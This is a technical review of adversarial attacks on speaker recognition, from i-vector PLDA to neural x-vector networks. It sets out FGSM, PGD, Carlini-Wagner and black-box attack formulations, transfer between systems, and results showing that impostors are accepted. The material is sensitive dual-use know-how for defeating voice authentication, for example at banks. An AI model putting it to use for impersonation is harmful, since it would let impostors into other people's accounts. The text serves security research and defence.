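# Adversarial robustness of speaker recognition systems, from i-vector PLDA to neural networks

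## How machines recognise speakers, and what an adversarial attack is

Speaker recognition is the automatic recognition of people by their voices. Banks use it to authenticate customers, makers of phones and smart speakers use it to tell users apart, and forensic examiners use it to compare recordings. A system's adversarial robustness is how well it still recognises speakers when someone alters a recording to mislead it. The alteration can be so small that a listener hears the same person saying the same words, perhaps with a faint hiss, while the system identifies the speaker as somebody else.

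Most of the research concerns two designs. The older one, i-vector PLDA, is a statistical model, part of which is trained on recordings without speaker labels. The newer one is a neural network trained on recordings labelled by speaker. Attackers can fool both. The best-studied defence, adversarial training, trains a model on attacks computed against it. It came from research on neural networks, and it is less clear whether it can be applied to i-vector PLDA.

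### From waveform to decision

Both designs share a pipeline, which *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) divides into training, enrolment and recognition. The input is a waveform, a list of numbers scaled between -1 and 1, here with 16,000 for each second of sound. Software cuts the waveform into short frames and computes a few dozen numbers for each, called acoustic features, which describe how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. The most common features, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, use frequency bands spaced roughly as in human hearing. Many systems then add the rate at which each feature changes, normalise the values to reduce the influence of the microphone and the room, and drop frames that contain no speech.

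The number of frames depends on the length of the recording, so the next stage condenses them into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the voice. The model that does this is trained beforehand on tens of thousands of recordings of thousands of people. Older systems use an embedding called an i-vector, which comes from a Gaussian mixture model, while newer systems compute the embedding with a neural network. When a user enrols, the system stores an embedding of their speech, and it later scores the embedding of each new recording against the stored one. The score may come from the cosine of the angle between the two vectors or from PLDA (probabilistic linear discriminant analysis), which calculates how much more likely the two embeddings are if they come from one speaker than if they come from two. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, which chooses among classes fixed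 at training, the system can enrol people whose voices were not in the training data.

The system uses the score differently in each task. In speaker verification, the caller claims an identity, and the system accepts the claim if the score S(x) of recording x reaches a threshold θ. In closed-set identification, the system compares the scores of all enrolled speakers and names the speaker with the highest, however low it is. Open-set identification also picks the highest-scoring speaker, but rejects the recording if that score is below θ.

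Suppose that a recording scores -3, 0.4 and -1 against Anna, Ben and Carla, and that θ is 1.45. A closed-set system identifies the speaker as Ben. An open-set system rejects the recording, and so does a verification system, whichever of the three the caller claims to be. To pass for Carla, an attacker has to raise her score from -1 to above 0.4 in closed-set identification, but to 1.45 in verification and open-set identification. Only the last two tasks use a threshold, which an attacker without access to the system's internals must first estimate.

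The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostor trials that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine trials that it rejects. Raising the threshold θ lowers the first and raises the second. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran an i-vector verification system at θ = 1.45, where it accepted 11.0% of impostors and rejected 1.0% of genuine users. To compare systems without choosing a threshold for each, researchers often quote the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. The FAR and EER are normally measured with impostors who simply talk, so they don't show how well the system resists an attacker who computes audio to fool it.

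### The attack as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is a recording x + δ, where x is the original and δ, the perturbation, is a list of small changes, one for each sample. Chen and colleagues wrote the search for δ in 2019 as a constrained minimisation:

minimise f(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| < ε for every sample i, and x + δ within [-1, 1].

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one sample. The second constraint keeps the result a valid sound file. The loss f measures how far the attacker still is from success. For verification it is

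f(x) = max{θ - S(x), -κ},

which falls as the score rises and stops falling once the score exceeds the threshold by a margin κ. For closed-set identification the highest score among the other speakers takes the place of θ. In the open-set case the target has to beat both.

It is not obvious that a tiny ε should achieve anything. The standard explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it starts from a linear score, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If the attacker moves each sample by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, every change pushes the score the same way, and the score rises by

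ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Three seconds of audio at 16 kHz hold n = 48,000 samples. With ε = 0.002 and weights of average size m, the score moves by 0.002 × 48,000 × m = 96m. Changing only one sample of average weight would require moving it by 96 to get the same effect, on a scale that is only 2 wide. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because the effects of its samples mostly cancel. If all the weights have size m and each noise sample is positive or negative with equal probability, the score typically moves by 0.002 × √48,000 × m, or about 0.44m, which is about 219 times smaller. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) tested attacks on speech recognition, where the task is to transcribe the words. A computed perturbation succeeded in 65% of cases, and random noise with the same peak size succeeded much less often.

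Real speaker recognition systems are nonlinear, starting with the conversion of the waveform into features. Researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one, and concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the raw score of the target class along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible because the score can rise steadily despite many small bends, and a steady rise is enough for the effects of small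 changes to add up.

### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient ∇f(x) gives, for each sample, how fast the attacker's loss changes when that sample changes. The attacker computes it by working backwards from the decision through the score, the embedding and the features to the waveform. Every sample then moves by the full budget in whichever direction lowers the loss:

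x′ = x - ε · sign(∇f(x)).

(Many papers have a plus sign here because their attack raises the system's own error instead of lowering the attacker's loss.) If the score is linear, this single step is the best attack within the budget. Otherwise, the step relies on the slope at the starting point, which may have changed by the end of the step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many smaller steps and measuring the slope afresh before each:

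xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ - α · sign(∇f(xₜ))).

If a sample differs from its original value by more than ε, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated FGSM as the one-step case of this procedure. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, which became the usual test for defences.

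Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes. The constant c sets the price of failure. If c is too small, the attack prefers to leave the recording alone; if it is too large, the attack ignores the size of the change. A binary search finds a value in between. The margin κ in f controls confidence: at κ = 0 the search is content with an example that barely crosses the line, while a larger κ demands one well beyond it, at the cost of a larger perturbation.

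Chen and colleagues compared these attacks in 2022 on an i-vector PLDA system with ten enrolled speakers. The system correctly identified the speaker in 99.8% of 1,000 unaltered recordings. The attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the model, and FGSM and PGD had a perturbation budget of 0.002. The last two columns measure the size and audibility of the perturbation, and higher values mean a less noticeable change.

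| Attack | Accuracy left | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.3% | 28.5 dB | 2.23 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 32.8 dB | 2.85 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 31.3 dB | 2.70 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 6.5% | 53.0 dB | 4.24 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 2 | 0% | 51.4 dB | 4.19 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 0% | 30.4 dB | 2.46 |

FGSM is the weakest attack here and one of the loudest, because it changes every audio sample by the maximum allowed, whether or not that helps. A defence tested only against FGSM has therefore faced an easy test. The Carlini-Wagner rows show that very little noise can fool the undefended system. With κ = 2, every recording fooled it at roughly a hundredth of the noise power that PGD used.

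### What a listener hears

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation, where power is the mean of the squared sample values:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_perturbation), in decibels (dB).

A perturbation of 0.002 at every sample has power 0.002² = 0.000004. Speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.07 has power 0.0049, which is 1,225 times as much, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 31 dB. FAKEBOB, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, averaged a similar 31.5 dB against an i-vector system with the same limit on the perturbation.

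Noise at 31 dB is hard to notice but not quite inaudible, even though it comfortably meets a recording-industry rule that *SirenAttack* (2019) cites, which says noise needs an SNR of at least 20 dB to pass unnoticed. In a 2019 listening study by Chen and colleagues, with 108 valid questionnaires, listeners reported noise in 10.7% of cases for clean recordings, 20.2% for adversarial ones with ε = 0.002, and 84.8% for adversarial ones with ε = 0.1. The same study asked another group whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. For adversarial pairs 54.6% said yes, against 53.7% for unaltered pairs, which suggests that the perturbation does not change whom people hear. However, the test was unlikely to reveal a modest change, because barely half of the listeners recognised a match even between two unaltered recordings.

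SNR predicts audibility poorly partly because a loud sound masks a fainter one close to it in frequency and time. The ratio is an average over the whole recording, so it doesn't reflect whether the perturbation sits under a loud vowel or in a pause. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers judge altered music clips and found a rank correlation of only 0.18 between SNR and the volunteers' similarity ratings. That figure probably understates how well SNR works for adversarial speech. Some of the clips had a shifted pitch or speed, which sharply lowers the ratio without adding noise, and none of the alterations came from an attack on a particular model.

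PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is meant to predict how a listener would rate the altered recording. It aligns the recording with the original, estimates the perceived loudness of both across time and frequency, and converts the differences into a quality score. The original version runs from -0.5 to 4.5, and later ones map the score onto the five-point scale of listening tests, on which 2 means poor, 3 fair and 4 good. If read on that scale, PGD's score of 2.7 lies between poor and fair. That rating is harsher than the listening study would suggest, since FAKEBOB also scores 2.7 at the budget where most listeners noticed nothing.

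PESQ scores correlated at 0.886 with people's ratings of compressed speech in *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025). However, several measures share the name "PESQ". In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found that two versions can differ by as much as 1.86 points on the same recording, and they note that the International Telecommunication Union withdrew the standard in 2018. They also found that the correlation with listeners' ratings dropped to 0.28 in a test that included a speech-enhancement system optimised for PESQ. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect with twelve expert listeners, who generally preferred enhancement models trained without PESQ as a goal. The score is therefore reasonable for ranking attacks within one study, as in the table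 above, but it is a poor basis for comparing studies and would mean little for an attack tuned to raise it.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit recordings and observe the output, which may include scores or only the final decision. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) classifies anything in between as grey-box, such as knowing the features but not the parameters. White-box access is rare outside the laboratory, but researchers use it because a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should withstand one with less.

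An adaptive attack uses what the attacker knows about the defence. For example, if the system filters each recording before scoring it, the attacker optimises the perturbation to survive the filter. A non-adaptive attack ignores the defence, and Lan and colleagues regard resistance to it as the minimum for a usable method. Results against non-adaptive attacks alone are weak evidence of how well a defence would work once attackers knew of it.

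Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack makes the system name one chosen person, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. In verification, the two are the same because the only enrolled speaker is the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Untargeted attacks are easier to carry out and so harder to defend against, which is why Chen and colleagues used them in their 2022 comparison. Their accuracy figures cannot be compared with the success rates of targeted attacks, which are what matter to someone trying to get into a particular bank account.

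Finally, an adversarial example made on one system may also fool another with a different architecture, training data or settings. This is called transfer. An attacker who cannot query the real target can build a substitute, attack that, and send the result to the target. An example that barely crosses the decision boundary on the substitute may well fail on the target. A larger margin κ makes this less likely, so attackers who rely on transfer choose a large κ and accept the extra noise.

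## The i-vector PLDA system and its weakness to small perturbations

An i-vector PLDA system consists of three statistical models and no neural network. One model describes speech in general, one condenses a recording into an embedding, and one scores pairs of embeddings. Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2011) gave the i-vector its standard form in *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification*. By 2018 neural embeddings had almost replaced i-vectors in research, as Novotný, Plchot and colleagues (2018) noted in *Discriminatively Re-trained i-vector Extractor for Speaker Recognition*, but i-vectors remained common in voice authentication products.

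### The background model and its statistics

The model of speech in general is a Gaussian mixture, which researchers call the universal background model. It treats the acoustic features x of a single frame, whoever is speaking, as a draw from one of K bell-shaped clusters, or components:

p(x) = π₁N(x; m₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x; m_K, C_K).

Here N is the Gaussian density, and component c has weight π_c, mean m_c and covariance C_c. A typical K is 2,048, enough for different components to cover different kinds of sound, such as particular vowels or hisses. Given frame t of a recording, the probability that it came from component c is

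γₜ(c) = π_c N(xₜ; m_c, C_c) / p(xₜ).

The system then adds up two quantities over all frames of the recording:

n_c = Σₜ γₜ(c) and f_c = Σₜ γₜ(c)(xₜ - m_c).

The zeroth-order statistic n_c is the effective number of frames that belong to component c. The first-order statistic f_c is the sum of those frames' offsets from the component's mean, so f_c / n_c is their average offset. If a speaker's "s" is sharper than most people's, the average offsets of the components that cover "s" reflect the difference. Neither statistic depends on the order of the frames.

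### The i-vector

With 24 features per frame, the offsets of 2,048 components make a list of 49,152 numbers. Five seconds of speech contain only about 500 frames, fewer than there are components, so most of these numbers would be guesswork if the system estimated each separately. The i-vector model assumes instead that the offsets vary together along a few hundred directions. If m is the list of all the background means and M the corresponding list for one recording, then

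M = m + Tw.

The total variability matrix T has one column for each direction, usually 400 to 600 of them, and w gives the recording's position along each. Before hearing any speech, the model expects each entry of w to follow a standard normal distribution. The i-vector is the most probable w given the recording's statistics, and it has a closed form:

w = (I + Σ_c n_c T_cᵀ C_c⁻¹ T_c)⁻¹ Σ_c T_cᵀ C_c⁻¹ f_c,

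where T_c is the block of rows of T that belongs to component c, and I is the identity matrix. The right-hand sum projects the offsets onto the directions in T and gives more weight to features that vary little within a component. The inverse on the left adjusts for the amount of speech.

In a toy case with one component, one feature, C = 1 and T = 0.5, the formula reduces to w = 0.5f / (1 + 0.25n). If the n frames lie on average d above the mean, then f = nd. With 400 frames, w is 1.98d, close to the 2d that would reproduce the offset exactly. With four frames, w is only d, because the formula gives less weight to the data when there are few frames, which keeps w closer to zero.

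An earlier method, joint factor analysis, used one set of directions for the speaker and another for the channel (the microphone, phone line and room). Dehak and colleagues found that the channel part also carried information about the speaker, so they merged the two sets. An i-vector therefore combines speaker differences with all other differences between recordings, and the scoring stage has to separate them.

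### Normalisation and the PLDA score

Before scoring, the system subtracts the average training i-vector from each i-vector and divides the result by its length, which puts every i-vector on a sphere of radius 1. Garcia-Romero and Espy-Wilson (2011) introduced the second step, called length normalisation, in *Analysis of i-vector length normalization in speaker recognition systems*. Real i-vectors do not follow a Gaussian distribution well, but after length normalisation a simple Gaussian model performed as well as more complicated models that allow for extreme values.

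That simple model is PLDA. In its common two-covariance version, an embedding is the sum of three terms:

embedding = μ + y + r, with y drawn from N(0, B) and r from N(0, W).

The population mean μ is the same for everyone. The term y belongs to the speaker and stays the same in all of that person's recordings, while r is new in each recording and absorbs the channel, the words and the speaker's mood. B is therefore the between-speaker covariance and W the within-speaker covariance. For an enrolment embedding e and a test embedding v, the score is the log-likelihood ratio

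S = log [ p(e, v | same speaker) / p(e, v | different speakers) ].

If the speaker is the same, e and v share one y; if not, they are independent. Since every distribution is Gaussian, the ratio has an exact solution, which Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021) set out in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*. When μ = 0 it is

S = 2eᵀΛv + eᵀΓe + vᵀΓv + k,

where the matrices Λ and Γ and the number k depend only on B and W. The first term grows as the two embeddings agree, and the next two correct for how unusual each of them is.

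PLDA differs from cosine scoring only in the weight it gives to different directions. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) shows that the two methods rank pairs identically if B and W are the same in every direction and all embeddings have length 1. In that case, an attacker only has to turn the test embedding towards the enrolled one.

### Which parts need speaker labels

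Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits all three models by alternating between estimating the hidden quantities with the parameters fixed and re-estimating the parameters from those estimates. For the background model, which is trained without speaker labels, EM computes γ for every training frame and then takes new weights, means and covariances as averages weighted by γ.

The same is true of T. In *Supervector Compression Strategies to Speed up I-Vector System Development*, Vestman and Kinnunen (2018) start from a random matrix, compute the i-vector w(u) of each training recording u along with its uncertainty, and then update each block of T:

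T_c = (Σ_u f_c(u) w(u)ᵀ) (Σ_u n_c(u) E[w(u)w(u)ᵀ])⁻¹.

This is in effect a linear regression of the offsets on the i-vectors. Dehak and colleagues trained T as though every recording came from a different person, even when they knew that some came from the same person, so T represents whatever varies in the training data, useful or not. When Novotný and colleagues added noisy and reverberant copies of the recordings to the training data for T, error rates mostly rose slightly. They attributed this to T using some of its capacity to represent the noise.

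PLDA needs labels that show which recordings share a speaker, though not the speakers' names, because EM cannot otherwise separate B from W. For example, suppose two people make two recordings each, and the four one-dimensional embeddings are 0.9, 1.1, -0.8 and -1.2. Their total variance is 1.025. If the two positive values come from one person and the two negative values from the other, 1.0 of that variance lies between speakers and only 0.025 within them. If 0.9 and -0.8 come from one person, and 1.1 and -1.2 from the other, almost all of the variance lies within speakers, and the embedding carries almost no information about identity. The values are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data would show which grouping is correct.

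In their 2022 comparison of attacks and defences, Chen and colleagues classify the whole i-vector PLDA system as unsupervised learning. The background model and T, which hold nearly all the parameters (about 50 million in a large system), are unsupervised, but the PLDA stage is not.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with mean 0, between-speaker variance 1 and within-speaker variance 0.25. The example leaves out length normalisation because it would turn every number into 1 or -1. A user enrols with an embedding of 1, and the system accepts a test recording if its score exceeds 0.

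The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the form that Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) use in *A Principle Solution for Enroll-Test Mismatch in Speaker Recognition*, which splits the score into a prediction for this user and a prediction for anyone. One recording at 1 is imperfect evidence about the user's typical value, so the model's best estimate is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, with a remaining variance of 0.2. A new recording adds its own variance of 0.25, so the predicted distribution is N(0.8, 0.45) for the user's next recording and N(0, 1.25) for a random person's.

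An impostor's recording has the value 0. Its density is 0.292 under the first distribution and 0.357 under the second. The score is the log of the ratio, log 0.82 = -0.20, so the system rejects the recording. If the attacker can raise the value to 0.2, the densities become 0.399 and 0.351, the score rises to +0.13, and the system accepts the recording.

With these variances the general formula is

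S = 1.78ev - 0.71(e² + v²) + 0.51.

For e = 1 the score crosses zero at v = 0.12, so the impostor needs a shift of 0.12, about a quarter of the standard deviation (0.5) between two recordings of the same person. This impostor started close to the threshold, and one at -1 would have to move almost ten times as far. But a real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker can shift all of them at once.

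The score peaks at v = 1.25 and falls below zero again beyond v = 2.38, where the value is too extreme even for this user. An attacker who followed the initial slope to v = 3 would get a score of -1.27 and be rejected.

### Gradients without a neural network

FGSM and PGD need the derivative of the score with respect to the input, and each step of the system is differentiable. When μ = 0, the derivative of the PLDA score with respect to the test embedding is 2Λe + 2Γv. Dividing a vector by its length is smooth except at zero. The matrix inverse in the i-vector formula always exists, because the matrix is the identity plus positive semidefinite terms, and it varies smoothly with n_c. The probabilities γ are ratios of smooth functions, like the outputs of a neural classifier. The chain rule combines these derivatives into a gradient for every feature of every frame.

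The Fourier transform and the logarithm that produce the features are differentiable too, except for the logarithm at zero, which software normally avoids by setting a small minimum value. The usual obstacle is the yes-or-no decision to remove frames without speech, but an attacker can keep the selection of frames fixed while computing the gradient. Engineers had already rebuilt the system in differentiable form to retrain it with speaker labels. *End-to-end DNN Based Speaker Recognition Inspired by i-vector and PLDA* (2017) includes a layer that exactly reproduces the calculation of the statistics, and *Factorization of Discriminatively Trained i-vector Extractor for Speaker Recognition* (2019) describes the background model, the i-vector extractor and PLDA as a series of small feed-forward networks. An attacker who sees only the scores can estimate the gradient by trying small changes to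 the input, as FAKEBOB does.

The toy i-vector from earlier shows how a small change in the features decisively changes the score. All 400 frames have the same influence on w, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises each frame by 0.1, a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. This raises the average offset by 0.1 and w by 0.198, almost the full step from 0 to 0.2 that gets the impostor accepted. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out over the 400 frames and typically moves w by only about 0.01.

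### The attack by Li and colleagues

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019) tested this on full-sized systems in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector Based Speaker Verification Systems*. They knew of only one earlier adversarial attack on speaker verification, which had targeted a neural network trained end to end. They used VoxCeleb1, which has 148,642 clips of 1,251 celebrities from YouTube interviews, and set aside 40 speakers for testing. Both of their i-vector systems had 2,048 components, 400-dimensional i-vectors and PLDA scoring. One used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), and the other used the log power at each frequency, which keeps more detail.

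The attack used white-box FGSM to perturb the test recording's features and left the enrolment recording unchanged. It raised the score in impostor trials and lowered it in genuine trials. Because the attack perturbed features, its budget ε is in feature units and cannot be compared with a waveform budget such as 0.002 or across the two feature types.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
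|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR, MFCC system | 7.20% | 82.91% | 96.87% | 18.14% | 16.65% |
| FAR, log-spectrum system | 10.24% | 96.78% | 99.99% | 99.64% | 69.95% |
| EER, MFCC system | 7.20% | 81.78% | 97.64% | 50.25% | 50.72% |
| EER, log-spectrum system | 10.24% | 94.04% | 99.95% | 99.77% | 88.6% |

At ε = 1, the system accepted nearly every impostor. The false acceptance rate (FAR) rose from 7.2% to 96.9% with MFCC features and from 10.2% to 99.99% with log-spectrum features. The equal error rates (EERs) show that moving the threshold would not have helped. Guessing would give an EER of 50%, and an EER near 100% means that almost all impostors score above almost all genuine users. Li and colleagues still consider the FAR more telling, because ordinary noise can also make a system reject its owner but rarely makes it accept a stranger.

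The researchers rebuilt audio from the altered log spectra at ε = 1, using the phase of the original recordings, to check whether people could hear the change. In a forced-choice test with 50 pairs, eight listeners heard an original, its adversarial version and a repeat of one of the two, and had to say which one had been repeated. They were right 51.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If every listener judged every pair, that is 206 correct answers out of 400, well within the range of chance. The test covered only the log-spectrum attack, so it doesn't show whether the MFCC perturbation is equally hard to hear.

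### Features and waveforms

In the white-box experiments, the altered features went straight into the system. A real attacker usually has to supply sound, and some sets of features don't correspond to any sound. The log-spectrum system cuts the recording into 8-millisecond windows that start every 4 milliseconds, so nearly every audio sample falls into two windows, but FGSM alters the windows as if they were independent. Software that rebuilds a waveform from them has to reconcile the overlapping parts, so the features of the rebuilt audio differ somewhat from the ones the attacker chose. The figures of 96.9% and 99.99% therefore apply to an attacker who can bypass the microphone and the feature extraction, and they may overstate what the same perturbation would achieve as sound.

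The system is also vulnerable without this shortcut. In their 2022 comparison, Chen and colleagues altered the waveform directly and saved each result as a 16-bit sound file before testing it, because rounding might destroy the perturbation. PGD could change each sample by only about 66 of the 32,768 levels between silence and full volume, yet it made the i-vector PLDA system misidentify the speaker every time.

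A small change to the waveform can produce a large change in the features because the features are logarithmic. In a nearly silent frequency band, a perturbation as strong as the existing sound can double the amplitude. This quadruples the power and raises its natural logarithm by 1.39, however faint both sounds are. An attacker can therefore change the features considerably in quiet parts of a recording while adding little volume.

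### Why a larger perturbation did worse

The FAR of the MFCC system fell from 96.9% at ε = 1 to 18.1% at ε = 5, although a larger perturbation budget should help the attacker. Li and colleagues suggest that beyond some size the perturbation stops working as an attack and becomes noise. Noise rarely gets impostors accepted, so the FAR drops, but it still disrupts genuine trials, which leaves the EER near 50%.

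The FAR probably falls because FGSM relies on the slope at the starting point, which is a poor guide over a long step. In the one-dimensional example, the same mistake carried the attacker past the user's range. Length normalisation prevents that exact failure in a real system, but the embedding can still turn too far or in the wrong direction. A large shift also moves frames from one component of the background model to another, so the slope computed for the old components no longer applies. An attacker with a large budget could use only part of it, so the fall in the FAR reflects a poor choice of attack and gives a defender no protection.

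An attack that measures the slope repeatedly should avoid much of this. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used a five-step attack similar to PGD in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, a follow-up with the same i-vector design. For a neural system, they report that the EER rose from 6.0% without an attack to 39.9% at ε = 0.3, 95.0% at ε = 1 and 99.96% at ε = 2. They describe a similar trend for the i-vector system but give no figures for it. This fits the explanation, but the largest budget was below the ε = 5 at which FGSM had failed. They also tried a method that changes one feature value at a time over 300 rounds, and its success kept growing up to ε = 5.

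### Transfer to other systems

The 2019 experiments also tested whether perturbations computed on one system would fool another that the attacker had no access to. The targets were the MFCC i-vector system and an x-vector system, whose embedding comes from a neural network trained to tell labelled speakers apart. The table gives each target's EER.

| Made on | Tested on | Passed on as | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 50 |
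|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-spectrum i-vector | MFCC i-vector | audio | 7.2% | 13.8% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 74.6% | 63.2% |
| MFCC i-vector | MFCC x-vector | features | 6.6% | 14.1% | 57.4% | 74.3% | 60.9% | 51.3% |
| Log-spectrum i-vector | MFCC x-vector | audio | 6.6% | 9.5% | 25.5% | 37.5% | 43.9% | 48.4% |

A perturbation made using the MFCC i-vector system raised the x-vector system's EER from 6.6% to 14.1% at ε = 1 and to 57.4% at ε = 5. Noise alone would push the EER no higher than about 50%, so values of 57% and 74% mean that the perturbation was still moving the scores in the intended direction. The neural network evidently relied on some of the same features of speech as the statistical model. However, both systems used PLDA and the same training speakers, which probably made transfer easier than it would be between unrelated products.

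Transfer was weakest when both the features and the model differed. The FAR then rose by at most about 30 percentage points, compared with about 50 when only the model differed and about 60 when only the features did. This was also the only test against the x-vector system in which the perturbation passed through actual audio. At ε = 1, which listeners could not detect, the perturbation raised the EER only from 6.6% to 9.5%. Stronger perturbations did more damage but were audible. Li and colleagues report that at ε = 20 people can hear a little noise but still recognise the same speaker.

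## How neural speaker networks differ, and how they fail

Li and colleagues attacked an x-vector system with perturbations generated from an i-vector system. The two systems follow the same pipeline, but in the x-vector system a neural network replaces the background model and the matrix T. The network learns to identify the speaker of each training recording, and the embedding is one of its intermediate outputs.

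### Inside an x-vector network

An x-vector network consists of an encoder, a pooling layer and a classification head, as Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) explain in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. The encoder works frame by frame. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the values below it, at the current frame and some of its neighbours, and sets negative results to zero:

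hₜ = max(0, A[xₜ₋₂, …, xₜ₊₂] + b).

The weights A and b are the same for every frame. Each further layer widens the stretch of speech that affects an output. Suppose the first layer covers frames t-2 to t+2, the second combines the first layer's outputs at t-2, t and t+2, and the third combines the second's at t-3, t and t+3. Each output of the third layer then depends on 15 frames, or about 0.15 seconds of speech. This is a time-delay neural network. It can respond to the way a sound changes, such as the glide within a vowel. The background model of an i-vector system treats each frame separately, so it can detect change only if the features include rates of change.

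The pooling layer turns a variable number of frames into a vector of fixed length. Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, pool by taking the mean and standard deviation of each encoder output over all n frames:

μ = (1/n) Σₜ hₜ and σ = √((1/n) Σₜ (hₜ - μ)²).

An output that alternates between 1 and 3 has the same mean as one that stays at 2, but their standard deviations are 1 and 0, so the standard deviation distinguishes them. The i-vector formula pulls the embedding towards zero when there is little speech. Pooling has no such correction, so a mean over four frames counts as much as one over 400. As with the i-vector, averaging preserves a small push in the same direction in every frame but mostly cancels random noise.

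After pooling comes the embedding layer, which multiplies the pooled vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The result, usually a few hundred numbers, is the x-vector. The rest of the classification head converts it into one score zₖ for each training speaker k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

### Cross-entropy and the angular margin

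Training adjusts all the weights to make p_y, the probability the network assigns to the correct speaker y, as high as possible. The standard loss is the cross-entropy, -log p_y, which is 0.01 when p_y is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

This loss almost vanishes once the correct speaker's score is well above the others, even if the embeddings of that person's recordings are still widely scattered. Many newer networks therefore use an additive angular margin. The head represents each training speaker by a direction, and the score becomes zₖ = s · cos θₖ, where θₖ is the angle between the embedding and speaker k's direction and s is a fixed scale. For the correct speaker y only, the loss adds a margin m to the angle and uses s · cos(θ_y + m), as if the embedding were further from that speaker's direction than it is.

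With s = 30 and no margin, an embedding 40° from its own speaker's direction and 60° from the only rival's has a loss of 0.0003, so training barely moves it. A margin of m = 0.3 radians, or 17°, increases the 40° to 57° in the loss calculation, which raises the loss to 0.25. Training then keeps moving the embedding towards its speaker's direction.

The angular loss suits cosine scoring because both depend only on angles. Joshi and colleagues combined the two, while Li and colleagues scored their x-vectors with PLDA. Neither choice limits how far a small change to the waveform can move an embedding. The margin separates ordinary recordings of different people, but the training data include no recordings altered to cross it.

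### Training speakers and enrolled users

The label y in these losses identifies a speaker in the training set. People who enrol later are usually not in that set, and the head has no output for them, so engineers discard the head after training and compare embeddings. Villalba and colleagues trained their 2021 network on one collection of celebrity interviews, VoxCeleb2, and tested verification on another, VoxCeleb1, where it reached an equal error rate (EER) of 1.94%. An attacker who wants to pass for an enrolled user therefore manipulates the score between two embeddings, which does not appear in the training loss.

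AudioNet, the neural network in the 2022 comparison by Chen and colleagues, is an exception. It performs closed-set identification without enrolment, so its classification head identifies the speaker directly. It was tested on different recordings of the same 251 people it was trained on. An attacker can therefore use the training loss directly and try to increase it.

### From AudioNet to self-supervised models

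AudioNet is a small convolutional network that slides its filters along the time axis of filter-bank features, which measure the energy in 32 frequency bands. A ResNet, or residual network, adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable because the gradient can pass through the additions unchanged. ECAPA-TDNN extends the time-delay network with attention, which uses weights computed from the recording. Its pooling layer replaces the plain mean with a weighted mean, Σₜ αₜhₜ, so that informative frames count for more.

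Other systems start from a general speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. These models learn by self-supervision, predicting hidden stretches of speech from the surrounding sound, without speaker labels. Their output replaces filter-bank features as the input to a speaker network.

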